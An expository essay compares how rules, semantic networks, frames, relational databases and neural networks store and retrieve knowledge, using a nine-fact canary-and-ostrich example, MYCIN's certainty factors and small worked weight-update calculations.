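# Knowledge in Rules, Semantic Networks, Databases and Neural Networks, and Why Neural Networks Resist Reflection

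## What it means to store knowledge in a format

Knowledge representation is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a machine can store knowledge and use it to answer questions. To tell a computer that canaries are birds, a programmer can write an if-then rule, link two concepts in a labelled graph, add a row to a database table, or train a neural network until it gives the right answer. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, compared such methods for decades. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990), he listed nearly a dozen, including rule-based systems, semantic networks, associative databases, neural networks and plain natural language, and argued that really hard problems would need several of them together.

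Two machines can give identical answers to the same questions while working quite differently inside. For someone who only ever asks those questions, the difference in structure may not matter much. It matters when that person wants, for example, to find out how the machine arrived at an answer, or to remove one mistaken fact and keep the rest. The structure also affects how long an answer takes, and sometimes whether one arrives in a reasonable time.

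### Structure and process

A *format* is a kind of structure for holding knowledge, together with the process that reads it and is used to answer questions from it. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) called a data structure by itself "impotent", because some process has to read it and act on it. What an entry stands for also depends on the program that uses it. One program might treat "canary, bird" as a statement that canaries are a kind of bird, another as a record that somebody's canary shares a cage with a bird, and a third as two unrelated items in a spelling list.

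Minsky (2005), in *The Emotion Machine*, likewise defines a representation as any structure in a brain that one can use to answer questions about some subject. Brian Cantwell Smith set a stricter test in his 1982 dissertation at MIT, which Rapaport (2004) reproduces in *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis*. An intelligent machine must contain structures that outside observers naturally take as an account of what it knows, and those same structures must help to cause its behaviour. A programmer's comment "birds fly", in a file that no process ever reads, meets the first condition but not the second. The numbers inside a neural network do cause its behaviour, but they fail the first condition because nobody looking at a table of them would take it for a set of statements about birds.

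### Nine facts

The differences between formats are easiest to see on a body of knowledge small enough to write out in full:

- Canaries are birds.
- Ostriches are birds.
- Salmon are fish.
- Birds are animals.
- Fish are animals.
- Animals breathe.
- Birds fly.
- Ostriches do not fly.
- Fish swim.

As it stands, this list is *declarative* knowledge. It states facts that any number of processes can read for different purposes. *Procedural* knowledge consists of steps for doing something. Philosophers similarly distinguish knowing that from knowing how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* contrasts knowing that Ithaca is in New York State with knowing how to play the piano.

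A program can hold some of the nine facts procedurally. For example, a routine can take the name of an animal and first check whether it is "ostrich". If so, it returns "does not fly". Otherwise it checks whether the animal is a bird and, if so, returns "flies". The routine gives the right result for canaries and ostriches, but it contains no general statement that birds fly and ostriches are an exception. That knowledge lies in the order of the two checks, and swapping them would make the routine return "flies" for ostriches. Another program can find out from the routine which animals fly only by giving it one name at a time.

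A second distinction, independent of the first, is between explicit and implicit knowledge. "Canaries are birds" is *explicit* because it is written in the list. "Canaries breathe" is *implicit* because it is not in the list, but a process can derive it by chaining canaries to birds, birds to animals, and animals to breathing. How much a store holds implicitly therefore depends on the process that comes with it. A program that can only look up whole sentences would find "animals breathe" in the list but could not tell that canaries breathe.

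### What a system knows and how it is written down

Suppose one programmer keeps the nine facts as a list and another builds them into routines, and both programs answer every question about animals correctly. In an obvious sense, the two programs know the same things. Newell tried to make that sense precise in his address.

Engineers can describe a computer in terms of voltages in circuits, bits, or the symbols and expressions that a program manipulates. At each level, they can mostly ignore the details below. Newell proposed another level, the *knowledge level*, directly above the symbol level. At this level, an observer describes a system, which Newell calls an "agent", by its goals, the actions open to it and what it knows. The observer then predicts that if the agent knows that an action leads to one of its goals, it will select that action. People often predict behaviour this way. Someone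 who says "He'll fix it, he knows about cars" needs no theory of the person's brain. Newell defines knowledge as whatever an observer can attribute to an agent so that such predictions work. An account of how the agent encodes that knowledge belongs to the symbol level.

Newell accepted the odd consequence that an agent holding a set of logical statements knows, at the knowledge level, everything that follows from them. No one knows everything that follows from the axioms of geometry, and philosophers had long used such counterexamples against similar definitions. Newell replied that the knowledge level is an approximation, and often a poor one. It is good for predicting that someone who knows arithmetic can add a column of figures, but bad for predicting whether someone still remembers a telephone number they have just looked up, which requires studying the machinery at the level below.

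The nine facts also run into a problem that Newell raised about logic in general, which is that anything follows from a contradiction. If "birds fly" means that every bird flies, without exception, then ostriches fly, because they are birds. But the list also includes the fact that ostriches don't fly, so by ordinary logic one can derive that salmon fly, or that canaries are fish. Nobody who hears the nine facts takes "birds fly" that way. It is a *default*, a statement that holds unless something more specific overrides it. The list doesn't mention defaults, so the process that reads it has to treat "birds fly" as one, which is a good reason to count the process as part of the format.

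Newell summed up the relation between the two levels in a slogan, "Representation = Knowledge + Access". Access takes computation, and in every format some knowledge takes more computation to reach than the rest. Newell showed how large the difference can be with a puzzle in which two diagonally opposite corner squares are removed from a chessboard and the remaining 62 must be covered with 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares. A program that represents the problem as all the possible ways of laying down dominoes has far too many to search. If the board is represented only as a count of black and white squares, the problem can be solved in a few lines. Opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each, and no arrangement can work.

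Access to knowledge can also improve without the knowledge changing. In *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, Dietterich used Newell's idea to distinguish programs that learn something new from programs that only become more efficient at using the knowledge they already have. Moving the nine facts from a list into a well-indexed database would be a change of the second kind. However, one such change is unlikely to make every use of the knowledge efficient. Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993) argued in *What Is a Knowledge Representation?* that a representation plays five distinct roles, which place different and sometimes conflicting demands on it.

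### Five requests

A fair comparison has to test every format on the same tasks, and five tasks cover most of what one might want from a store of facts.

| Request | Example | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Derive | Does a canary breathe? | Combining stored facts into a new one |
| Invert | Which things fly? | Going from a property back to the animals that have it |
| Justify | Why hold that ostriches do not fly? | Finding what the belief rests on |
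| Correct | Change one fact and nothing else | Locating a fact and altering it without damage to the others |
| Survey | What is believed about fish, and does anything conflict? | Going through the store by topic and comparing its contents |

Inversion can make a lookup much harder. A printed telephone directory contains the information needed to find a number from a name or a name from a number, but its entries are sorted by name, so only the first lookup is quick.

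Correcting a fact should change the conclusions that depended on it, but nothing else. Suppose somebody entered "salmon are birds" by mistake. Fixing this should leave the other eight facts alone, but the system should now conclude that salmon swim, not that they fly. A format can fail by disturbing facts unrelated to salmon, or by changing the one sentence without updating the conclusions drawn from it.

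To justify a belief or survey a set of them, a system has to reason about its own knowledge as well as about ostriches and fish. An adequate justification here would cite the specific fact about ostriches and explain why it overrides the general one about birds. A survey of fish should find that salmon are fish, that fish are animals and that fish swim, along with the implicit fact that fish breathe, and it should find no conflict. A survey of birds should find the conflict over ostriches and recognise it as an exception. Newell mentioned a related example from the computer scientist John McCarthy, in which a program learns that Mary has the same telephone number as Mike and that Pat knows Mike's number. The program should then report that it does not know whether Pat knows Mary's number. Newell remarked that a program must model itself to talk about what it doesn't know, because it has to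 identify which of its data structures are the source of its knowledge about Pat.

### Neural networks and language models

A neural network consists of many simple units with connections between them, and each connection has a number, its *weight*. Minsky described the most common sort of unit as having one part that adds up evidence and another that makes a decision by means of a threshold. With two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the unit computes the total

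*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

and outputs 1 if *s* is above the threshold and 0 if it isn't.

A toy unit can decide whether an animal flies. Its input *x*₁ is 1 if the animal is a bird, *x*₂ is 1 if it is an ostrich, and its threshold is 0.5. The weights start at 1 and 0. For a canary the total is 1, so the unit correctly outputs 1 (flies). For an ostrich the total is also 1, so the unit wrongly gives the same output. Training then lowers by 0.1 the weight of every input that was on. The weights become 0.9 and −0.1, and the ostrich's total falls to 0.8, which is still too high. After the third such correction the weights are 0.7 and −0.3. The ostrich's total is then 0.4, below the threshold, and the canary's is 0.7, above it, so the unit classifies both birds correctly.

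The total and the output that the unit computes for a particular animal are *activations*, and they differ between the canary and the ostrich. The weights are the same for both because they stay fixed once training ends. Every correction about ostriches also lowered the weight for "bird", and two more would have brought it down to 0.5, causing the unit to wrongly classify the canary as unable to fly.

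Practical networks arrange their units in layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as inputs to the next, and the units in the middle carry no handy labels such as "ostrich". They also replace the all-or-nothing threshold with a graded response. This lets a training program work out, for each weight *w*, how the network's error *E* would change if that weight moved slightly, and then move the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

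new *w* = old *w* − *η* × ∂*E*/∂*w*

where *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. Training repeats this over an enormous number of examples.

A *language model* is a neural network, now usually with billions of weights, that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. During training, the network processes vast amounts of text, and the corrections to its weights raise the probability of the token that actually followed. After "A canary is a small yellow", a trained model should give "bird" a much higher probability than "fish". To write a reply, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and ratings of its answers to turn it into the kind of chatbot most people have used. Nobody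 has to enter the nine facts, because the model learns them from sentences about canaries and ostriches and somehow stores them in its weights.

Such a model will accept all five requests in ordinary English and reply fluently to each. By Newell's definition, if it answers questions about animals correctly, it knows the nine facts just as a database does. But the reason it gives for saying that ostriches do not fly may have little to do with the computation that produced that answer.

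Minsky thought this kind of gap was built into neural networks, and in 1990 he named it the problem of opacity. He claimed that what a network has learned sits in its weights, where the network can use it but outside processes lack what Newell's slogan calls access. He concluded that a mind made of such networks will have trouble with reflection, or reasoning about its own knowledge. Both claims can be tested on language models. The first could be true and the second false, since a system might learn a good deal about its own knowledge just by observing what it does. Minsky suspected that human brains get around the problem mostly in this way.

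## Rules, semantic networks and databases

Before language models, people usually put knowledge into computers by writing it down one fact at a time. Programmers have long used rules, semantic networks and databases for this. Each format stores "ostriches do not fly" in a definite place where a person or another program can find it. This makes them a useful comparison for neural networks, whose knowledge Minsky considered inaccessible to other processes. The three formats differ considerably in how well they handle the five requests, and all of them have some difficulty with the ostrich example.

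### Rules

A *rule* is an if-then statement that a program applies when its condition holds. The nine facts become nine rules, in which *x* stands for any creature:

- If *x* is a canary, then *x* is a bird.
- If *x* is an ostrich, then *x* is a bird.
- If *x* is a salmon, then *x* is a fish.
- If *x* is a bird, then *x* is an animal.
- If *x* is a fish, then *x* is an animal.
- If *x* is an animal, then *x* breathes.
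- If *x* is a bird, then *x* flies.
- If *x* is an ostrich, then *x* does not fly.
- If *x* is a fish, then *x* swims.

A rule system also needs a working memory and an interpreter. The working memory holds facts about the current case, such as "Pip is a canary". The interpreter compares the rules with these facts and selects which rules to apply.

The interpreter can work in either direction. *Forward chaining* starts from the known facts. If the memory contains only "Pip is a canary", one rule matches, and the interpreter adds "Pip is a bird". Two more rules then match, so it adds "Pip is an animal" and "Pip flies". The rule about animals adds "Pip breathes". The interpreter stops when no rule can add anything new. By then it has derived everything that follows about Pip, including facts that may not be needed.

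*Backward chaining* starts from the question. To find out whether Pip breathes, the interpreter looks for rules that end in "*x* breathes". It finds one, which requires Pip to be an animal. Both birds and fish are animals, so there are two ways to show this. If the interpreter tries fish first, it finds that Pip would have to be a salmon, and it gives up on fish because nothing in the memory supports this. It then tries birds, reaches the rule about canaries, and finds in the memory that Pip is a canary, without ever checking whether Pip flies.

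The best-known system to use backward chaining is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infectious diseases. It grew to about 500 rules, according to van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*. One rule is, roughly, that if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and able to grow without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence that it is *Bacteroides*. To identify an organism, MYCIN retrieved the rules with conclusions about identity and worked back through their conditions. If no rule could supply a needed fact, it prompted the physician for it, and if the physician didn't know, it skipped the rule. In a sample consultation about a 55-year-old man with bacteria in his blood, after some fifty questions, it listed four organisms that might be responsible and recommended gentamicin, an antibiotic that covered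 all four.

### When rules conflict

Now suppose the working memory contains "Olga is an ostrich". Forward chaining adds "Olga does not fly" and "Olga is a bird", then uses the second to add "Olga flies". The interpreter needs a policy for choosing between the two contradictory conclusions.

The interpreter could apply whichever rule comes first in the list. The programmer then has to put the ostrich rule above the bird rule, so part of the knowledge about ostriches lies in the order of the rules. The interpreter could also prefer the more specific rule. A common way to do that is to count conditions, but "*x* is a bird" and "*x* is an ostrich" are one condition each, so the interpreter would have to use the rule that ostriches are birds to determine which is narrower. Or the programmer could rewrite the general rule as "If *x* is a bird and *x* is not an ostrich, then *x* flies", but it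 would need more exceptions for penguins, kiwis and parrots with clipped wings.

Minsky considered it unimaginative to follow policies such as taking the first rule on the list. He suggested that when two pieces of knowledge disagree, it may be better to ignore both and consult something else, such as a record of what worked in similar cases. He thought rule-based systems were generally poor at expressing what is typical and handled exceptions too passively.

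He also doubted the main advantage claimed for rules, that a programmer can fix a mistake just by adding another rule. Van Melle's account of MYCIN is more favourable, describing each rule as a self-contained piece of medical knowledge that an expert can add, change or delete without drastically affecting the system's performance. Minsky agreed that adding rules usually works well at first, but he argued that beyond toy problems, each added rule becomes more likely to interact with the others in unexpected ways.

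This can happen with the nine rules. Someone thinking of salmon adds "If *x* swims, then *x* does not fly". Someone else adds that ducks are birds and that ducks swim. The system now derives that ducks fly and that they don't, although neither person wrote anything that looked wrong beside the existing rules. Nine rules make 36 pairs, and 500 rules make 124,750. The two rules in most pairs are unrelated, but there are too many pairs to check by hand. MYCIN probably had less trouble with this than Minsky's argument would suggest, because it covered a narrow field and most of its rules only added some evidence for a conclusion instead of settling it.

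### Certainty factors

MYCIN weighed that evidence with *certainty factors*, numbers from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The rule about *Bacteroides* had a factor of 0.6, which the program multiplied by the certainty of the rule's condition. A condition with several parts was only as certain as its least certain part.

If two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors *X* and *Y*, MYCIN combines them as

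*X* + *Y*(1 − *X*)

With factors of 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The 0.6 leaves a gap of 0.4 to complete certainty, and the second piece of evidence closes half of it. The order makes no difference, since 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 is also 0.8.

A reader cannot tell from the number 0.8 alone which rules produced it. Two rules with factors of 0.75 and 0.2 also produce 0.8, as does a single rule with a factor of 0.8. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains that MYCIN stored only the running total for each conclusion. MYCIN could still show a physician which rules it had used, because it could retrieve them separately. Another program that received only the 0.8 could not recover them.

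Other distinctions are also lost in a certainty factor. *Pseudomonas* is an aggressive bacterium that often kills and resists most common antibiotics, so the rules gave it extra weight to ensure that MYCIN considered it when choosing a treatment. Its certainty factor therefore mixes how likely the infection is with how bad it would be to miss it. A factor of 0.2 could also mean either that a finding raises the probability by a well-measured 20% or that the expert suspected a connection and was only 20% sure of it.

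The total even depends on how the programmer divides up the rules. Suppose any of three symptoms suggests a disease with a factor of 0.5, and a patient certainly has all three. One rule with the condition "A or B or C" gives a total of 0.5, while three separate rules bring it to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875 as each is applied. The higher figure might surprise an expert who thought of the symptoms as a single clue.

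Certainty factors can also deal with rules that disagree, though not in a way that helps with ostriches. At first MYCIN simply subtracted the evidence against a conclusion from the evidence for it. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring a conclusion to 0.999, and a single opposing rule of strength 0.8 would then drag it down to 0.199, just below the 0.2 at which the program stopped taking notice. From about 1977 MYCIN used a gentler formula for factors of opposite sign:

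(*X* + *Y*) / (1 − the smaller of |*X*| and |*Y*|)

This turns 0.999 and −0.8 into about 0.99. But if the rule that birds fly has a factor of 0.9 and the rule that ostriches don't fly has a factor of −0.9, Olga's total is 0, the same as if the system had no evidence about her. The formula treats the two rules as conflicting evidence, although the second is an exception to the first.

Certainty factors also had theoretical problems. *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* shows that their original definition is inconsistent with the formulas for combining them, and that the scheme needs pieces of evidence to be independent of each other once the truth of the conclusion is fixed. Two laboratory tests that always agree violate this condition, so the program would count one clue twice. The MYCIN team knew about many of the weaknesses and kept the scheme largely because the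 program's decisions were so good in practice. Heckerman and Shortliffe's *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* describes belief networks, a later alternative that overcomes many of the limitations. These are graphs that show explicitly which facts depend on which others, and with what probability.

### Semantic networks

A *semantic network* is a graph whose nodes are concepts and whose labelled links are relations between them. It is not a kind of neural network, despite the similar name. Ross Quillian developed an influential version in the 1960s as a model of how people remember the meanings of words. The nine facts make nine links:

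- canary —is-a→ bird
- ostrich —is-a→ bird
- salmon —is-a→ fish
- bird —is-a→ animal
- fish —is-a→ animal
- animal —can→ breathe
- bird —can→ fly
- ostrich —cannot→ fly
- fish —can→ swim

To find out whether a canary breathes, a program starts at "canary" and looks for a link to "breathe". If there isn't one, it follows the is-a links up to "bird" and then "animal", where it finds the link. This is called *inheritance* because a concept takes on the properties of the concepts above it. *Semantic Memory Redux* (Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic, 2012) uses dogs to show how inheritance reduces the amount to be learned. Someone who had to learn separately that Scottish terriers breathe, move and have livers might never learn about Airedales.

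Inheritance also handles exceptions simply. To find out whether an ostrich flies, the program starts at "ostrich", finds "cannot fly" there, and stops before it reaches the link from "bird" to "fly". The general fact is a default that applies only when the search finds nothing closer, so nobody has to put links in a special order or rewrite the fact about birds to add penguins.

The method fails when a concept has two parents with conflicting properties. Suppose ducks are both birds and farm animals, and the network has a link for "farm animals cannot fly". Both answers are one step from "duck", so the program can't use distance to choose between them and again needs a policy for conflicts.

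### Do people store facts this way?

In 1969 Quillian and the psychologist Allan Collins tested the network as a model of human memory. They showed people sentences such as "A canary can fly" and measured how long they took to press a button for true or false. If people find such facts by climbing a hierarchy, each extra link should add time. The results fitted this prediction well. People took about 1.3 seconds to confirm that a canary can sing, a fact about canaries in particular, nearly 1.4 seconds to confirm that it can fly, a fact about birds, and nearly 1.5 seconds to confirm that it has skin, a fact about animals. Collins and Quillian estimated that moving up one link took roughly 75 milliseconds.

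Later experiments found exceptions. Rips, Shoben and Smith (1973) found that people are quicker to confirm that a dog is an animal than that a dog is a mammal, although "mammal" should be closer to "dog" in the network. People also confirm typical examples of a category faster than unusual ones, even when both are one link away. Familiarity might also explain some of the original result, since people have heard much more about canaries singing than about canaries having skin.

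Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic tried to remove such influences by teaching people invented material. In one experiment, participants studied coloured shapes with a hierarchy hidden in their features, then judged sentences such as "All pink things are empty". In two others, they learned nested categories of made-up bugs or a whole tree of new categories. The pattern that the hierarchical model predicts appeared only in a fourth experiment, in which participants had learned the hierarchy as pairs of category names. Murphy and colleagues concluded that people can store a hierarchy and draw inferences from it, but find this difficult and avoid it when they can.

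People do seem to draw such inferences when they have no other information. If a friend said they had bought a "muffelet", a new kind of dog, most people would assume that it has four legs and probably barks. The evidence against Collins and Quillian therefore concerns how people usually retrieve familiar facts. It is no reason for programmers to avoid inheritance, since a computer can follow a few links in far less than 75 milliseconds.

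### Frames

Minsky (1974), in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, argued that most theories had cut knowledge into pieces that were too small and too separate to explain common sense. He proposed larger ones. A *frame* is a record for a concept or a typical situation, with named slots, many of which already contain default values. The nine facts fit into six frames:

| Frame | Slots |
|---|---|
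| Animal | breathes: yes |
| Bird | kind of: animal; flies: yes (default) |
| Fish | kind of: animal; swims: yes (default) |
| Canary | kind of: bird |
| Ostrich | kind of: bird; flies: no |
| Salmon | kind of: fish |

With facts this simple, frames differ little from a semantic network. A program looks in the relevant slot and, if the slot is empty, goes to the frame above. The advantage of frames is clearer with something like a child's birthday party. Minsky's party frame has slots for clothes, the present, games, decorations, the meal and the cake, and its defaults include hide and seek, balloons and candles. A slot can also have conditions. The present, for example, must please the host, and the guest must buy and wrap it.

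Minsky borrowed a short story from the computer scientist Eugene Charniak to show what such a structure might do. Jane gets an invitation to Jack's birthday party and wonders whether he would like a kite. She goes to her room and shakes her piggy bank, which makes no sound. Most young readers understand that Jane wants to buy Jack the kite and has no money, though the words "present" and "money" never appear in the story. A birthday party frame has a slot for a present and a condition that somebody must buy it, so a program with this frame has somewhere to look for the connection the story leaves out.

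The defaults are loosely attached, so that better information can replace them. Minsky (2005), in *Resourcefulness*, gives the example of an apple, which a person might assume is red until they see that it is green. Having the likely answer already in its slot also saves a search. But a frame can fill a gap with a false stereotype, and Minsky warned in 1974 that badly chosen defaults could become "paralyzing collections of irrational biases".

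He also apologised in the same paper for often proposing representations without specifying the processes that would use them. Without those processes, "flies: yes" could be either a default or a strict rule.

### What does a link mean?

William Woods's main complaint about semantic networks in *What's in a Link* (1975) was that researchers drew nodes and arrows, gave them English labels and relied on readers to supply the meaning. A node for "telephone" with a "colour" link to "black" could stand for either the idea of a black telephone or the claim that telephones are black.

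The animal network has the same problem. The links from "animal" to "breathe" and from "bird" to "fly" are both labeled "can", but every living animal breathes, while some birds can't fly. Someone might also add "Pip is-a canary" for an individual bird, although "is-a" elsewhere links one kind of animal to a broader kind. If "canary" has a link recording that it is a popular breed, a program that inherits properties through is-a links will then reach the absurd conclusion that Pip is a popular breed.

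A programmer can fix this by using separate labels for membership and inclusion, and for strict facts and defaults, and writing the search program to treat each label differently. Woods argued that somebody has to do this work. Later designers went further and gave their links exact logical definitions, though this required more computation.

### Relational databases

A *relational database* is a set of tables that a user can query by any column without knowing how the computer stores the data. Edgar Codd, a mathematician at IBM, proposed the idea in 1970 in *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks*. Many databases of the time arranged records in trees or chains, and a program had to follow the right path through them. A file might list employees by department, which made it easy to find everybody in accounting but tedious to find out where a particular person worked. Rearranging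 the file could break programs that depended on the old paths. Codd's central demand was that users should not have to know how the machine organises its data.

He based his model on set theory. Given sets *D*₁, *D*₂, …, *D*ₙ, a relation is a set of rows (*d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₙ) in which each value *d*ᵢ comes from the corresponding set *D*ᵢ. A set has no order, so knowledge can't be hidden in the order of a table's rows, as it can in the order of a list of rules.

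The nine facts fit into two tables. One, called *Kinds*, holds what each animal is:

| Name | Parent |
|---|---|
| canary | bird |
| ostrich | bird |
| salmon | fish |
| bird | animal |
| fish | animal |

The other, called *Abilities*, holds what each can do:

| Name | Action | Able |
|---|---|---|
| animal | breathe | yes |
| bird | fly | yes |
| ostrich | fly | no |
| fish | swim | yes |

To find out what birds can do, a user selects the rows of *Abilities* where the name is "bird" and reads off the action. To find out which things fly, the user selects the rows where the action is "fly" and "able" is "yes", and reads off the name. The two queries differ only in which column they start from. The database might go through every row or use an index that lists the rows by action, much as a telephone company could keep a second directory sorted by number. The choice affects the query's speed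 but not its result.

The inverse query returns only "bird", because the table has no row for canaries. To find them, the database *joins* the two tables. It pairs each row of *Kinds* with any row of *Abilities* that has the parent's name, which produces canary–fly, ostrich–fly, salmon–swim, bird–breathe and fish–breathe. Selecting "fly" leaves canaries and ostriches. The query must then remove any animal that has its own row with "fly" and "no", leaving only canaries. The database handles the exception only if the person who writes the query remembers that there may be one.

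That join doesn't show that a canary breathes, because it climbs only one level, from "canary" to "bird", and breathing is a property of animals, one level further up. A second join would reach it, but a hierarchy can have any number of levels, and the operations in Codd's original model can't express "keep going until you reach the top". Database languages later added recursive queries that can, but the user has to ask for the chain explicitly, whereas a semantic network normally answers questions by following it.

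### What a missing row means

A user might also ask whether salmon fly. No row connects salmon or fish with flying, so the database would normally answer no, just as a traveller who finds no 3:15 train in the timetable concludes that there isn't one. Raymond Reiter named this practice the *closed-world assumption* and formalized it in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1978). Under this assumption, a statement is false if the database does not imply it.

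The closed-world assumption saves a lot of writing. An airline can list the flights it operates without listing every pair of cities it doesn't fly between. But the assumption is safe only when the list is complete. The two tables have no row about singing, so the closed-world assumption wrongly implies that canaries don't sing. Under an *open-world* assumption, whether they sing would be unknown.

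In Newell's telephone-number example, a closed-world database would wrongly treat a missing fact as false and infer that Pat does not know Mary's number. MYCIN avoided this error by storing negative facts explicitly. An entry for burns with a certainty factor of −1 means that the patient definitely has none, while no entry means that the program has not yet determined whether the patient has burns.

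The assumption can also lead to contradictions if a store may contain alternatives. Suppose a store contains "Pip is a canary or an ostrich" and nothing else about Pip. It implies neither that Pip is a canary nor that Pip is an ostrich, so the assumption makes both false, but the stored statement requires one of them to be true. Ordinary tables avoid this problem because a row can't hold an "or" of this kind, but this also means they can't record that someone who saw Pip knew only that it was one or the other.

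### Knowledge graphs

Databases and semantic networks have largely merged in the *knowledge graph*, which stores facts as links between entities and lets users query them on the scale of a large database. Each fact is typically a triple, such as (canary, is a kind of, bird). A user can leave any part of the triple blank and ask the system to fill it in, so "What is a canary?" and "Which things are birds?" are equally easy to express. Decades earlier, MYCIN stored patient information in a similar form, with a certainty factor attached to each triple.

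One of the largest public examples is Wikidata, a database anyone can edit, which the organisation behind Wikipedia launched in 2012. It has more than 100 million items, which held about 1.65 billion statements in early 2025. Editors can attach a reference to a statement, so readers can often see where a claim comes from. Wikidata also separates "instance of", for an individual like Pip, from "subclass of", for a kind like canaries. The old is-a link blurred this distinction, and editors can still choose the wrong relation. A missing statement usually means only that nobody has added it. Some language models now look up facts by writing queries for such stores.

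### How the formats handle the five requests

| Request | Rules | Semantic networks | Relational databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derive | Well | Well for inherited properties, badly for complicated conditions | Badly, unless the query spells out the steps |
| Invert | Possible, with a search | Well, if the program can follow links both ways | Very well |
| Justify | Well, if the system records the rules it used | Well, by showing the path | Partly, by showing the rows |
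| Correct | Easy to change a rule, harder to foresee the effects | Well | Very well |
| Survey | Badly, unless the program can read its own rules | Well by topic, partly for conflicts | Very well by topic, partly for conflicts |

Rules are strongest at derivation because a condition can have any number of parts. "If *x* is a bird and *x* has clipped wings, then *x* does not fly" is an ordinary rule, but a simple semantic network cannot easily represent it because each link connects only two things. For the same reason, rules are awkward to use in reverse. To list everything that flies, a program has to find the rules that conclude that something flies, work back through their conditions to canaries and ostriches, and then check whether another rule excludes either of them.

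All three formats can produce some justification, though it may be shallow. When a physician once asked MYCIN why it had ruled out streptococcus, the program printed the rule that could have identified it and showed that the rule had failed because the bacteria were not spherical. The rule did not explain why a spherical shape mattered. A semantic network can show that "cannot fly" is closer to "ostrich" than "fly" is, which reasonably explains why the exception takes precedence. A rule system that relies on the order of its list can give only that order as a reason.

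Correcting "salmon are birds" takes one change in a rule system, a semantic network or a database. In the network and the database, the next search will find that salmon swim, because both work out such conclusions when queried. A forward-chaining rule system may already have stored "Sam flies" in its working memory, about a salmon called Sam. Deleting the bad rule doesn't remove that conclusion unless the system has kept track of what each conclusion was derived from. A database can also be harder to correct if its designer uses one wide table with rows such as "canary, bird, animal, breathes". The fact that birds are animals then appears once for every kind of bird, and a correction has to change every copy.

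Finding everything stored about fish takes a single query in a database, or following the links around one node in a semantic network. MYCIN could similarly pick out its rules about blood cultures, because its rules followed a few standard patterns that the program could read. Finding conflicts is harder. A database can reject an entry that would leave it with both "ostrich, fly, yes" and "ostrich, fly, no", but it will accept "bird, fly, yes" beside "ostrich, fly, no". A program could search a semantic network for every concept whose own link contradicts one it inherits, and it would find the ostrich. It would also find "salmon cannot swim" if somebody had typed that by mistake, but it couldn't determine from the links which of the two was the error.

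## Neural networks: knowledge spread over numerical weights

Rule systems, semantic networks and databases each have an entry for "ostriches do not fly", but nobody writes such an entry into a neural network. After training, the fact depends on several weights, most of which also affect other facts.

### Two facts in three weights

A very small network is enough to show how this works. It has three inputs, which stand for bird, canary and ostrich, and one output, which stands for "flies". A canary is both a bird and a canary, so its input is (1, 1, 0). An ostrich's input is (1, 0, 1). The output is a weighted sum of the inputs, as in the earlier toy unit but with no threshold, and it should be 1 for the canary and 0 for the ostrich. The three weights therefore have to satisfy *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1 and *w*₁ + *w*₃ = 0. Two equations can't fix three unknowns, so infinitely many sets of weights work.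 Here are three of them, with their outputs for the two familiar birds and for an unknown bird, whose input is (1, 0, 0):

| Set | Weights | Canary | Ostrich | Unknown bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, −1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | (1/3, 2/3, −1/3) | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

Set A looks like the rule that birds fly, with an exception for ostriches. Set B looks like a record that canaries fly and nothing else does. Set C doesn't look much like either. Someone who asked only about canaries and ostriches could not tell the three apart. The sets give different outputs for the unknown bird because that output is the weight on "bird", which the two facts don't determine.

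Which set training finds depends on where the weights start. If the error is *E* = ½(target − output)², the training rule given earlier becomes

Δ*w* = *η*(target − output)*x*

Suppose *η* is 1/2 and all three weights start at 0. One step on the canary makes them (1/2, 1/2, 0). A step on the ostrich makes them (1/4, 1/2, −1/4), and another on the canary makes them (3/8, 5/8, −1/4). If training keeps alternating, the weights approach set C, which has the smallest sum of squares of all the solutions. A network that started at A or B would stay there, since it would have no errors to correct.

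Large networks have the same freedom. In *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues trained 27 transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on facts about invented families. All 27 reached 100% accuracy on the training facts. For half the families, the researchers left out who the parents were, although this followed from the other facts. One network got more than 98% of the missing facts right and another got less than 40%. The 27 differed only in a random seed and the strength of a penalty on large weights.

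### Correcting one fact

Now suppose the small network has set C and someone wants to teach it that canaries do not fly. The canary's target is 0 and its output is 1, so a single step with *η* = ½ changes the weights by

½ × (0 − 1) × (1, 1, 0) = (−1/2, −1/2, 0)

The new weights are (−1/6, 1/6, −1/3). The canary's output is now 0, as intended. The correction had nothing to do with ostriches, but it also changed the ostrich's output from 0 to −0.5, because half of it was added to the weight for "bird", which the two animals share.

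In general, a step on an input *x* changes the output for another input *x*′ by

*η* × (target − output) × (*x* · *x*′)

where *x* · *x*′ multiplies the two inputs component by component and adds up the results. It measures how much they overlap. The unknown bird overlaps with the canary just as much as the ostrich does, so its output also falls by a half, from 1/3 to −1/6. That seems reasonable, since a person who learned that canaries can't fly might well become more doubtful about other unfamiliar birds. When a change spreads to other inputs in a useful way, researchers call it *generalisation*. When it damages an answer that was already right, they call it *interference*. Both come from the same term in the formula, and nothing in the training rule can tell them apart.

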